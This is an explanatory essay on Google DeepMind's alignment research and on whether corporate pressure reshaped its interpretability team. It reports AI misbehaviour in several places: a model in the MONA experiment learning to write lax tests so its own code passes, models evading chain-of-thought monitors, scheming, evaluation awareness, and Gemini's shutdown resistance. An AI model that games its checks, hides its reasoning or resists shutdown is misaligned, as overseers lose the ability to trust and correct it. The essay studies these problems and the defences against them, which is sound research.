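Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, depends on honest arguments being easier to defend than dishonest ones. Much of Google DeepMind's theoretical work concerns when that is true.

The early theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent that uses vastly more. In experiments, however, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little advantage over a judge working alone. They also compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges did better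 with debate on every type of task, so a second debater does help to expose bad arguments.

That left the problem of obfuscated arguments, which hide a false step among many others. Google DeepMind's answer is prover-estimator debate, in which one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and no longer has to choose one to attack. The prover must then say which probability is unreasonable.

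Suppose a false claim rests on 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. An opponent who has to attack one step will pick the right one 1% of the time. An estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. The probability that all the steps are true is then at least

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{100}(1-p_i) = 1 - 100 \times 0.01 = 0$$

which is no support at all for the main claim. To win, the prover would have to show that some particular estimate is too low, and its own obfuscation prevents it from doing so.

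However, an honest prover with 100 sound steps may face the same estimates, and it is hard to argue over whether a step is certain or only 99% likely. The method therefore suits arguments whose conclusions hold even if the probabilities are slightly wrong. It is unclear how many of the arguments that matter for safety meet this condition.

Most of the amplified oversight group's effort now goes into experiments on debate, but by July 2026 ASAT had not published them, so outsiders can't yet tell whether debate works better with current models than it did in 2024. The group has published a study of people checking facts in AI answers. Evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but when they were also shown the AI's reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much and become less accurate. A debate judge also sees AI reasoning, but with an opponent trying to discredit it.

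### MONA

Amplified oversight is meant to improve the judge. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which the team introduced in January 2025, instead limits what a model can gain by fooling the judge. It targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits the action at step $t$ only with its immediate reward $r_t$ and an overseer's approval $a_t$:

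$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

The overseer bases approval on how useful the action looks for the future, not on its later results. The model can therefore still learn long plans, provided the overseer can see why each step is useful.

In one of the MONA experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. MONA prevented this. Suppose the program passes strict tests 60% of the time and lax ones always. Ordinary training credits strict tests with 0.6 and lax ones with 1.0, so the model learns to write lax tests. Under MONA, the program's later result doesn't affect the reward for writing the tests. If the overseer rates strict tests at 0.8 and lax ones at 0.5, the model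 learns to write strict tests. If the overseer can't tell them apart and rates both at 0.7, training still doesn't favor the lax ones. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to detect the hack.

MONA also blocks good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. If an odd-looking set of tests would lead to a much better program but the overseer rates the tests at 0.4, the model will learn not to write them, whereas it could have learned their value through ordinary training. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that commentators first took for a mistake. An overseer who shared their judgement would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. A company using MONA would thus give up some of the superhuman performance that makes reinforcement learning attractive, and would probably lose more of it as models overtook their overseers.

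### When models need to write their reasoning down

A monitor can read a model's chain of thought without access to its activations, but researchers have disagreed about how far to trust that reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

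Shah and Farquhar disagreed with what they recall as the prevailing view, that such results made the chain of thought useless. They reasoned that a model can follow an easy hint without writing anything, so its text may be only a justification after the fact. But a transformer can do only a limited number of computations in sequence before it has to produce a token, so on a hard task that needs longer reasoning, it must use its own text as working memory. Many of the worst kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as planning sabotage that nobody notices, should require reasoning this long.

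ASAT tested this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The researchers made the bad behaviour harder to carry out in set-ups from earlier studies of unfaithful reasoning. The models then exposed their reasoning in the chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. They could learn to hide their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* cites research from METR and Google DeepMind as evidence that reasoning is more faithful on harder tasks.

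The argument doesn't cover harm that is easy to cause. ASAT therefore also tests models for stealth and situational awareness, to find out what they could do without monitoring and whether they could evade it. The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Models mostly reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing, and further training could weaken that tendency. The team has built an automatic rater to measure how readable the reasoning is, and a framework for deciding when developers can train on it without making it less readable.

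Readable reasoning can also mislead a monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a log of the model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The institute warned that models from one family may share blind spots. The comparison is weak evidence about monitoring in general, because OpenAI didn't disclose how many records it used or explain why the monitor missed more violations with the chain of thought. Still, it is a reason not to treat the necessity argument as sufficient, because even if a model has to write down the relevant information, a monitor may accept the excuse that comes with it.

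### Measuring hidden reasoning

The necessity argument depends on how models are built, so a new design could weaken it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies the argument with a measure that researchers can calculate, called opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret.

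A model that performs about 100 sequential steps per token has an opaque serial depth of about 100, however long it reasons, because it outputs a readable word after those steps. Looping the information through the same layers eight times before each word would raise the depth to about 800. If the model passed vectors to itself instead of words over 1,000 tokens, the depth would be about 100,000, and the model would not need to write down any of its reasoning.

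Google DeepMind applied the measure to one of its own models in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). DiffusionGemma refines a whole block of text over as many as 48 passes, whereas most language models write one token at a time. The result depends mostly on whether the information it carries from one pass to the next counts as interpretable. If it does, the model's depth is at most 23,571, about 1.1 times the 21,235 of a comparable Gemma 4 model. (These figures are large because they include the many operations that have to happen in order within each layer.) If it doesn't, the depth is roughly 48 times as large in the worst case, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes.

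*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a follow-up that began as a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tries to settle this question. It proposes a stricter standard for interpretable steps, based on their origin in natural language. Anyone who knows a model's architecture, training recipe and intended use could apply the standard before training begins. Ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning, doesn't change whether a step qualifies. This makes the standard practical for rules about architecture, but a model could meet it and still learn to write reasoning that nobody understands. Developers would need a separate check on readability, such as ASAT's automatic rater.

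### The essay on reasoning transparency

In September 2026 Shah and Anca Dragan made the policy argument in "The case for reasoning transparency", an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Google's new platform for writing about AGI. They call the chain of thought a window into a model's reasoning that developers must try to keep open. According to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, they argue that a loss of transparency is not inevitable and that developers and regulators should face the trade-offs directly. One option is to limit opaque serial depth, and another is to let developers exceed a limit if they can show that the less transparent system is just as easy to monitor.

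The issue had become urgent that month. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion piece, reports that OpenAI's newly released Astra used "recurrent depth", which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, and that OpenAI acknowledged being less able to monitor the model. OpenAI had reportedly restricted the technique so that its researchers could still follow the chain of thought. An OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, summarised by Inc. Russia, found that newer models increasingly solve hard tasks without detailed written steps. The study attributes this partly to architecture, but also to greater capability, training methods and efforts to save computation.

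A limit on depth would address only the architectural part. It would also raise computing costs. OpenAI had found earlier that a small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computation. The second option avoids a fixed limit but needs a trustworthy test of monitorability, and the British result suggests that such tests can depend heavily on which monitor the testers use.

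Shah and Farquhar believe that ASAT's work helped produce a "tentative industry consensus" on the value of chains of thought. Some evidence supports this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish evaluations of how monitorable their models are, and Redwood Research wants companies to report externally verified information about hidden reasoning, with opaque serial depth as the proposed measure. But a company can accept the consensus and still give up some transparency for efficiency, as Astra's design illustrates. The DeepMind Institute's essays don't represent Google's official view, so Shah and Dragan's proposal doesn't commit Google to a limit.

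### What ASAT added, kept and dropped

Alignment evaluations, another part of the agenda, also involve a choice between important and feasible work. Shah and Farquhar think a test that works on a deceptively aligned model would be hugely important but looks intractable. The team has settled for "honeypots", real situations from deployment that give a model an opportunity for sabotage. These might catch an early scheming model, but probably not a very competent one. Google DeepMind is also preparing for alignment to fail, and in June 2026 it published a roadmap for securing the AI agents it uses internally (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself*).

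| Line of work | When it would be useful | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Mainly once models exceed their judges | Kept, with most effort now on experiments |
| MONA | Mainly once models can plan hacks that overseers miss | Developed to the stage of small experiments |
| Causal alignment | Long-horizon theory of agents' beliefs and goals | Kept |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Now | Added as a priority around 2024, then expanded |
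| Opaque serial depth | Now, for judging new architectures | Added |
| Deep alignment | Now, in Gemini's training | Added |
| Honeypot evaluations | Now, for early schemers | Added |
| Basic research on sparse autoencoders | Uncertain | Dropped as a priority |

Slow, theoretical work continued, including prover-estimator debate. The causal alignment group proved that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world, and that researchers can recover this model from the agents' behaviour. A team planning only for AGI within a few years would have had little reason to continue such projects. However, ASAT hasn't published how many people work in each area, so the theoretical groups may have shrunk relative to the rest.

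Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders can't have caused the decision to prioritize experiments on monitoring, because the decision came too early. Shah and Farquhar write that these experiments became a priority "a couple of years ago", which puts the decision around mid-2024, when the interpretability team was still training hundreds of autoencoders. They made monitoring a priority because it seemed plausible that Google would soon need it. The disappointing results also don't explain why ASAT later began working on Gemini's training. Shah and Farquhar attribute that change to the similarity between current models and those that might automate AI research, and to the possibility that such models will arrive soon.

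## The reasons the researchers give

Most of what outsiders know about why the interpretability team changed course comes from the team itself. Its members took part in the discussions, but they worked for the company whose influence is in dispute, so their account needs checking.

### More capable models and disappointing methods

One reason Google DeepMind gave in December 2025 was that AI models had become more interesting to study. Newer models showed signs of scheming and evaluation awareness that earlier ones hadn't. Researchers had also become better at deliberately training such behaviour into a model, which lets them practise on a model whose hidden behaviour they already know.

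Ambitious reverse-engineering had also disappointed the team, both in its own work and in other groups'. The team mentions the persistent reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders and self-repair, the tendency of networks to compensate for damage. Suppose one component adds 5 points to a model's score for the right answer. A researcher switches it off to measure its effect, but a later component then adds 4 more points than before. The score falls by only 1, so the first component looks unimportant. Some researchers try to avoid these problems by building models that are interpretable from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for frontier models.

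Existing methods also struggle with agents and long reasoning. Many estimate how much a tiny change in an activation would affect the output. This works for a single prediction, because the model's probabilities for the next word shift smoothly. Once the model picks a word and continues from it, a tiny change usually makes no difference but occasionally leads to another word and a different line of reasoning. Agents are harder still because they also respond to search results and error messages from outside the network.

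The team's last reason was that AGI might arrive within two to five years. It is unclear how much this mattered, because Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a different probability of AGI arriving that soon probably wouldn't much change how he would divide the safety community's effort. He would devote much of it to the possibility that AGI comes soon and some to projects that need more than five years.

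In July 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance of interpretability being "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of it being "a medium big deal". He had become more pessimistic about ambitious reverse-engineering but much more optimistic about cheap monitoring and about explaining particular behaviours. One of his mistakes illustrates why he distrusts evidence that only interpretability researchers can judge. In "A toy model of universality" he found what looked like good evidence for his hypothesis, but later work showed that he had got some of it wrong. He doesn't much mind if a method's inventors missed some nuance, as long as the method finds hidden goals faster than its rivals.

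The team gives so many reasons for the same conclusion that it is hard to tell which of them changed anyone's mind. It says the strongest argument is now that the new approach seems to have an impact. Most of the successes it cites came after it had cut back its work on autoencoders, so they may be a good reason to continue, but they can't have caused the decision to cut back.

### Autonomy and getting methods into Gemini

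In a list of common objections, Google DeepMind denies that the team advocates this approach because it needs to prove itself useful to Google. It says the team has "a lot of autonomy" to pursue long-term impact and thinks this approach is the best one. It also denies that the programme is just applied interpretability, in which the goal is a real task such as catching today's misuse.

Nanda had made nearly the same claim 11 weeks before the post, in the second half of his 80,000 Hours interview, *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (2025). He said the team had "quite a lot of autonomy" over what to work on, but he was explaining that getting a technique into a production model is much harder than deciding to study it.

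The people who decide what goes into Gemini care whether a technique works and what side effects it has, such as false alarms on ordinary requests. They also care how much it costs to run and how much work it takes to implement, which Nanda thinks researchers often forget. He imagines a "Golden Rule Gemini", in which his team finds the model's concept of being ethical and switches it on permanently. This would add very little computation, but somebody would have to change highly optimised code that many other teams rely on, and those teams would have to check that nothing broke. A separate classifier that only reads the model's finished text meets much less resistance.

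Nanda therefore looks for techniques that colleagues want today and that could also help with AGI later. Adding a safety check to a monitor that already exists for an ordinary purpose is easier than persuading busy engineers to build something new. He argues that safety work that doesn't make models at least somewhat more useful is probably bad safety work, though he exempts some research, such as evaluations.

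His manager, Rohin Shah, described similar constraints to Wiblin on 4 December 2025, three days after the team's post. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly harm something else. Shah said that the company cares about safety but can do only a few things at a time to improve it, so outsiders would do best to treat the company as apathetic rather than hostile.

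The team can therefore have all the autonomy it claims and still respond to Google's needs. If researchers want their work in Gemini and know that expensive, complicated methods are unlikely to get there, they don't need to be told to study cheap, simple ones. But a safety team with no interest in profit would also prefer cheap, simple methods, because a technique has to be used to prevent harm.

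### Whether the reasons came before the decision

Wiblin recorded the interview on 17 and 21 July 2025, more than four months before the post. Nanda had published an article called "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI" about two months before the interview. The team therefore did not invent its main reasons to justify the December announcement. But both the article and the interview came after the team's first big decision, in March, when it moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders.

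| Stated reason | Early dated evidence | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful AI may arrive soon | The 2025 safety plan, parts of which date from late 2024 | Before March 2025 |
| Ambitious work disappointed the team | The write-up of the harmful-request experiment | With the March decision |
| Existing methods struggle with long reasoning | The same write-up, which included plans to interpret reasoning models | With the March decision, though only as a plan |
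| Models show new behaviour worth studying | The July interview, which covers shutdown resistance | After March, before December |

The December post opens with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, so that case can't have prompted the team's decisions that spring. The team says in a footnote that the case is only an unusually clear illustration and that its real reasons come from lessons learned over many projects. Evaluation-aware behaviour was also almost unknown before 2025, so new model behaviour better explains what the team took up than why it cut back on autoencoders.

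### Earlier arguments from outside Google

In its answer about Google, the Google DeepMind team says its approach broadly matches what Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and the academics Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt had argued for outside the AI companies. The team thanks all three for making such points before it did and for influencing its thinking. Shlegeris and Casper also commented on drafts of the post, so they could have objected if the team had misrepresented them. Another example is Hendrycks's 2021 list, which left out interpretability, though he was not proposing a more practical version of the field.

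If people with no Gemini to ship reached the same view, a researcher could hold it without commercial pressure. But these outsiders were not entirely independent of the team. Nanda praises Redwood for talking to company researchers throughout its projects, and Shah told Wiblin that Redwood's work on AI control was probably the outside research most useful to Google DeepMind. The outsiders and the team may agree partly because they have persuaded each other.

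The outside arguments also don't explain why the interpretability team became more receptive to them in 2025. Some had been around for years, and Shah had accepted many of the same points well before the team did, yet the team still spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The poor experimental results are the obvious explanation, but a change inside Google could have had the same effect.

### Facts against the team's own case

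The team acknowledges several points that weaken its argument. It cites a study in which sparse autoencoders seemed to make better detectors of personal information than other methods, though they did worse on English-only data. It says it is hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering. It answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up, and accepts that in a strictly technical sense it is.

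Nanda was similarly careful about results that supported his position. When Wiblin mentioned the probes that had detected harmful requests almost perfectly, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people would probably be more impressed than they should be, because users constantly try to break a model's refusals but had hardly had a chance to attack a monitor based on probes.

In his December talk, Nanda said that the ambitious research had been basically useless for the problem with Sonnet 4.5, where a simple steering vector worked. The unpolished talk was blunter than the published post but made the same argument, which is mild evidence that the post gives the researchers' real reasons.

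These admissions make the scientific part of the account more believable. They give less support to the claim about autonomy, because nearly all of them concern research, and the post directly addresses the question about Google in only a few sentences. A Google employee risks little by admitting that a method failed, but could risk much more by saying that management had wanted something else. The team does acknowledge that its access to frontier models, training data and computing power affects which projects it chooses, but that access is an advantage of working at Google.

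### What employees might not say

The company's computing budgets, staffing plans and rejected proposals would be the best test of the team's autonomy, but employees of a large company don't usually publish such records. The claim of autonomy would look much weaker, for instance, if managers had turned down several slow, theoretical projects in 2025, and stronger if they had approved them.

Nanda's account of how safety researchers gain influence suggests another reason for discretion. He told 80,000 Hours that they can have a large effect as technical advisers whom decision-makers trust, and he named Shah as someone who does this well. He thinks advisers earn that trust partly by saying plainly when an alarming demonstration isn't dangerous. Such an adviser would have good reason to raise a complaint about the company privately, though that doesn't mean any complaint existed.

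Nanda openly declines to discuss some subjects. He won't say publicly when he expects AGI or how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, because he believes people would give his answer too much weight. When Wiblin suggested that regulation might protect readable chains of thought, Nanda said he wasn't a policy person and avoided the broader question. He also published his article on deceptive AI in a personal capacity. His silence on a subject is therefore poor evidence about what he thinks, though all of this has innocent explanations and none of it is evidence of pressure from Google.

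Former employees can often speak more freely, but the reports of Engels's and Chughtai's departures do not mention pressure on interpretability research. If a former team member said that managers had pushed for the change, that would be stronger evidence against the autonomy claim than current members' denials are for it.

### Hiring and changes of mind

Even honest testimony can't rule out selection through hiring and departures. Suppose 100 good researchers apply to a company, half of whom prefer work that is usable soon and half slow basic science. The company hires 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, which gives it 15 pragmatists and 5 basic scientists. If 10% of the pragmatists and 30% of the basic scientists then leave each year, about 83% of those remaining after two years are pragmatists. None of them has changed their mind or received an order, and all can truthfully say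 they are doing the research they think best.

The numbers are invented, but Shah described this kind of hiring to Wiblin. He said that over the previous year or two, ASAT had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write an interesting paper about it. He still valued research taste and conceptual ability, and he was talking about ASAT as a whole, not just interpretability. But the interpretability team had only about eight people in mid-2025, so a few hires could change its outlook. Nanda recruited Engels, persuading him to leave his PhD early. Engels had co-led the study in which sparse autoencoders failed to improve on simple probes, though Nanda doesn't say he hired him for that reason.

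Staff selection is a poor explanation of the March decision, because the same people changed direction. Nanda, Conmy and Rajamanoharan worked on both the improved autoencoders of 2024 and the experiment that led the team to cut back. Nanda joined Google DeepMind as an individual researcher, not to lead a pragmatic programme, and took over unexpectedly a few months later when the previous lead stepped down. Hiring might help explain why the team kept to its new course, but only in part, since its members still disagreed in December about how much basic science to do.

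People can also come to share their colleagues' views without noticing any pressure. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he finds it "a bit hard" to maintain a very different perspective from the people around him, and that it takes active effort. He was advising listeners on whether to join companies that care less about safety, but the same could happen to him at Google DeepMind. Shah is the colleague whose influence on these questions is best documented. He is a safety researcher who had held many of these views for years, so adopting a colleague's view needn't mean adopting a product team's priorities. Nanda's temperament may also have mattered. He told Wiblin that short feedback loops motivate him, which would make proxy tasks appealing to him wherever he worked.

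## What Google's corporate situation could explain

In its strongest version, the corporate explanation is that Google made some projects easier than others, without necessarily telling the interpretability team what to study. Managers who are short of computing power may give it to researchers whose work helps Gemini. Hiring and promotion can favour people who like such work, and internal reviewers can hold back papers. Product teams ask for help with today's problems, and researchers who agree get to study a frontier model whose activations outsiders can't see. After a few years, the team could sincerely conclude that near-term problems were the best ones to work on. Its claim to have a lot of autonomy would be true even though Google had caused the change in its views.

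This version is compatible with everything the researchers have said, so their statements can't refute it. The dates of Google's decisions are more useful, because a decision could have caused the change in research goals only if it came first.

### A research lab becomes a product unit

DeepMind began with the idea that "you'd only be researching", as one person told Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups. The lab was never entirely separate from Google's business, since it earned revenue by selling services to the rest of Alphabet. But commercial pressure increased after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 and Google declared a "code red" over the threat to its search engine. In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, and the combined unit took on the development of Gemini.

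The merger caused friction. About two dozen Google employees told Bloomberg Businessweek about the difficulties of a unit that had to improve commercial products while doing research, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, which summarises the magazine's report of 17 June 2024. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

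The corporate pressure was real, but its timing doesn't fit the interpretability team's turn toward pragmatic research very well. The team took up sparse autoencoders after the merger, and six weeks after the Businessweek report it released Gemma Scope, which wasn't tied to a product. The pressure may have taken two years to affect a small research team, but an explanation that allows such a long delay would fit almost any date for the turn.

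Google DeepMind's leadership changed much later, on 5 August 2026, when Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chair, so reports from September call him chair. Google didn't appoint a new chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers said the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View and reduced DeepMind's independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving and said the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Koray Kavukcuoglu. *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* (Jungco) cites a Reuters finding that some Google Cloud leaders saw Kavukcuoglu's appointment as good for commercialisation.

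None of this can have caused a decision that the interpretability team made 17 months earlier. But one engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while, so part of the shift may predate the announcement. The engineer gave no dates and did not say whether the changes affected the safety teams.

Google has also changed its mind about where responsibility work belongs. In April 2024, its *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams would move into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In 2026, Google planned to move the AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its policy organisation. That team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a report on the Russian technology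 site iXBT. It may not include the people who moved in 2024. Still, if being close to the models helped this kind of work then, the later move gave up some of that benefit.

### Computing power and staff

Google has far more money than most AI developers, which is evidence against the idea that it couldn't afford slow research. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) argues that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do blue-sky research with less worry about revenue. A start-up that has to impress investors every year would find that harder.

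Computing power is scarce even at Google, however. Hassabis told Semafor, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that companies now have to balance serving models to customers with training new ones. Other research has to compete with both for computing power. One engineer in Nolan's account said that Google usually responds to underperformance with a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". That could leave an interpretability team with fewer resources, but the engineer was talking about the company in general. The release of Gemma Scope 2 suggests that DeepMind's interpretability team still had plenty of computing power in 2025.

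The best-documented case of Google moving researchers involves AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original paper's authors over the previous year. Some went to Gemini-related projects. Others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, so Google was not simply turning scientists into product engineers. The interpretability team, by contrast, stayed together under the same leader and chose new problems within its own field.

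Nolan's recruitment figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track research and engineering staff. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2022–23 it made 49% of all such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the more research-minded staff were the ones looking for jobs elsewhere, which could gradually leave the company with people who prefer applied work.

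But the figures on specialisms don't show a general move from science to products. Over the past year, 19.2% of the people who left specialised in language models and multimodal systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. The company gained expertise in robotics and in machine learning for science. If Google were replacing scientists with Gemini engineers, the pattern should be the opposite, unless rivals were hiring those engineers away faster than Google could replace them. That is quite possible, since a quarter of those who left went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. The data also covers thousands of people, so it may not reflect changes in the interpretability team, which had about eight people in mid-2025.

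Promotion could have a stronger effect than hiring. If Google promotes researchers mainly for work that reaches a product, then someone who spends three years reverse-engineering a small network gives up salary and influence. Researchers would learn this by watching who gets promoted. Google doesn't publish the figures needed to test this explanation, such as promotion rates for product-facing and theoretical safety researchers.

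### Publication review

In early April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the report described stricter vetting, more bureaucracy and a six-month wait for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that researchers said the company had held back work showing that its own models performed worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

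Google had a commercial reason to be more careful about publishing. Márquez points out in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that Google had invented and published the transformer, the design that OpenAI used for its GPT models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

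At least one security researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had already left partly because of such friction. Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, moved to Anthropic in March 2025. Willison (2025), in *5th March 2025*, reports that he was frustrated by the difficulty of publishing his research after the merger. His work is close enough to safety research to make this explanation plausible, though it isn't mechanistic interpretability.

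However, these rules should have pushed the interpretability team to continue its basic research on sparse autoencoders, especially if its researchers mainly wanted to publish. That research used open Gemma models, revealed no product's weaknesses and gave competitors little they could sell. Applied work on Gemini can expose weaknesses and help competitors. For example, a study of why Gemini resists shutdown could embarrass Google, and a detector that makes chatbots cheaper to monitor is commercially valuable.

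The rules could also have encouraged the turn indirectly, since researchers may prefer getting a method into a product if publishing becomes slow and uncertain. But this team kept publishing. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists conference papers from 2025 on Matryoshka autoencoders and other dictionary methods, as well as a workshop paper arguing that models' written reasoning isn't always faithful. Smith and colleagues posted their research snippets, including the negative results, without turning them into papers. The informal updates on Engels's author page include work on what causes safety-relevant properties in Gemini and on simple agents that find differences in behaviour between models.

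Some of the published work was unflattering to Google, such as the accounts of Gemini's shutdown resistance and frustration. This is evidence against a strict ban on publishing product weaknesses. Milder filtering could still have happened, because papers that a reviewer stops leave no public trace. The probe paper gave no results from real use. Reviewers may have removed them, or the safety team may have left them out to avoid telling attackers how often its defences fail.

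### Safety reports and the Frontier Safety Framework

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google showed that it would let safety documentation lag behind a release. It released an experimental version in late March 2025 and published the model card, which summarises the model's safety tests, about three weeks later. Critics said the delay broke Google's promises to governments about openness, and 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter in August. Google replied that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand.

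This happened within weeks of the interpretability team's decision to cut back on autoencoders, but the connection is weak. A late report shows that a company was in a hurry to release a model, not that anyone wanted less research into how the model works. Haste could increase demand for quick investigations of strange behaviour, since a release team has days or weeks to find out what is wrong and can't wait for a complete account of the network.

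Changes to the Frontier Safety Framework fit the corporate explanation better. Google published the first version in May 2024. In February 2025, Google added a section on deceptive alignment and proposed automated monitoring of a model's reasoning as an early precaution. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covered and expanded the discussion of models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct them or shut them down.

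These revisions meant that Google needed monitors and explanations of suspicious behaviour for its own use, and the interpretability team later supplied both. The February revision came a month before the team's decision. But safety researchers helped write the framework, so the influence could have gone in either direction. A monitor for deceptive models is also an odd example of commercial pressure, because a developer with no customers would need one too.

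That February, Google also removed from its AI Principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, a change with a clearer business motive. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner resigned from the safety team in June over the deal. By October, two more researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, had left over military work, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Google said that it has a consistent process for reviewing such contracts, which includes checking them against its AI principles, and that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns.

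The military contracts show that Google will override strong objections from its researchers when it wants something enough, which makes pressure on a safety team easier to believe. Of the people who resigned, Liguori spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her employment contract, and Turner wrote publicly about months of failed advocacy inside the company. In the reports of their departures, they object to military use, and nobody mentions managers steering safety research toward products. Neither Liguori nor Kirsch worked on the interpretability team, though, so they might not have known if this happened.

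### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026, six weeks after the change of leadership, Google launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI rather than a research department. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) names its leaders as Hassabis, Shane Legg, who is also managing editor, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They said the institute would give Google, DeepMind and outside researchers a place to debate AGI's effects on society, and that contributors would not always agree.

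The DeepMind Institute's first essays covered economic policy, utopian thinking, frontier model testing, and Shah and Dragan's case for reasoning transparency. The limits on model design that Shah and Dragan propose could require Google to give up some efficiency. Legg also told the Financial Times that a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

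A company that tolerated only product work probably wouldn't sponsor the institute. But essays cost very little compared with computing power, and they can help a company's reputation with regulators. So the institute is weak evidence about freedom of speech at Google and almost no evidence about research budgets.

### What each explanation predicts

If corporate pressure caused the turn toward pragmatic research goals, one would expect the team to do more work that products can use and release fewer tools for outsiders. One would also expect slow theoretical work to shrink across ASAT, because the other safety groups work for the same company, and the changes to follow changes in Google's business.

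If disappointing results caused the turn toward pragmatic goals, the team would likely have changed direction soon after getting those results, dropping the methods that failed and leaving unrelated research alone. People outside Google who saw similar results would likely have reached similar conclusions.

| What happened | Corporate pressure | Disappointing results | Which it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
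| The team spent heavily on sparse autoencoders in 2024, after the merger | Predicts less of this | Fits, since the practical tests came later | Results |
| The team cut back in March 2025 | No particular reason for that month | Predicts it | Results |
| Probes went into Gemini | Predicts it | Fits, since probes won the tests | Fits both |
| The team released Gemma Scope 2 | Predicts less of this | Predicts less of this too | Neither |
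| Causal theory and new forms of debate survived | Predicts their decline | Fits, since the tests did not concern them | Results, weakly |
| Outsiders had argued for practical work | Doesn't explain it | Fits, though some argued it before the results | Results, weakly |
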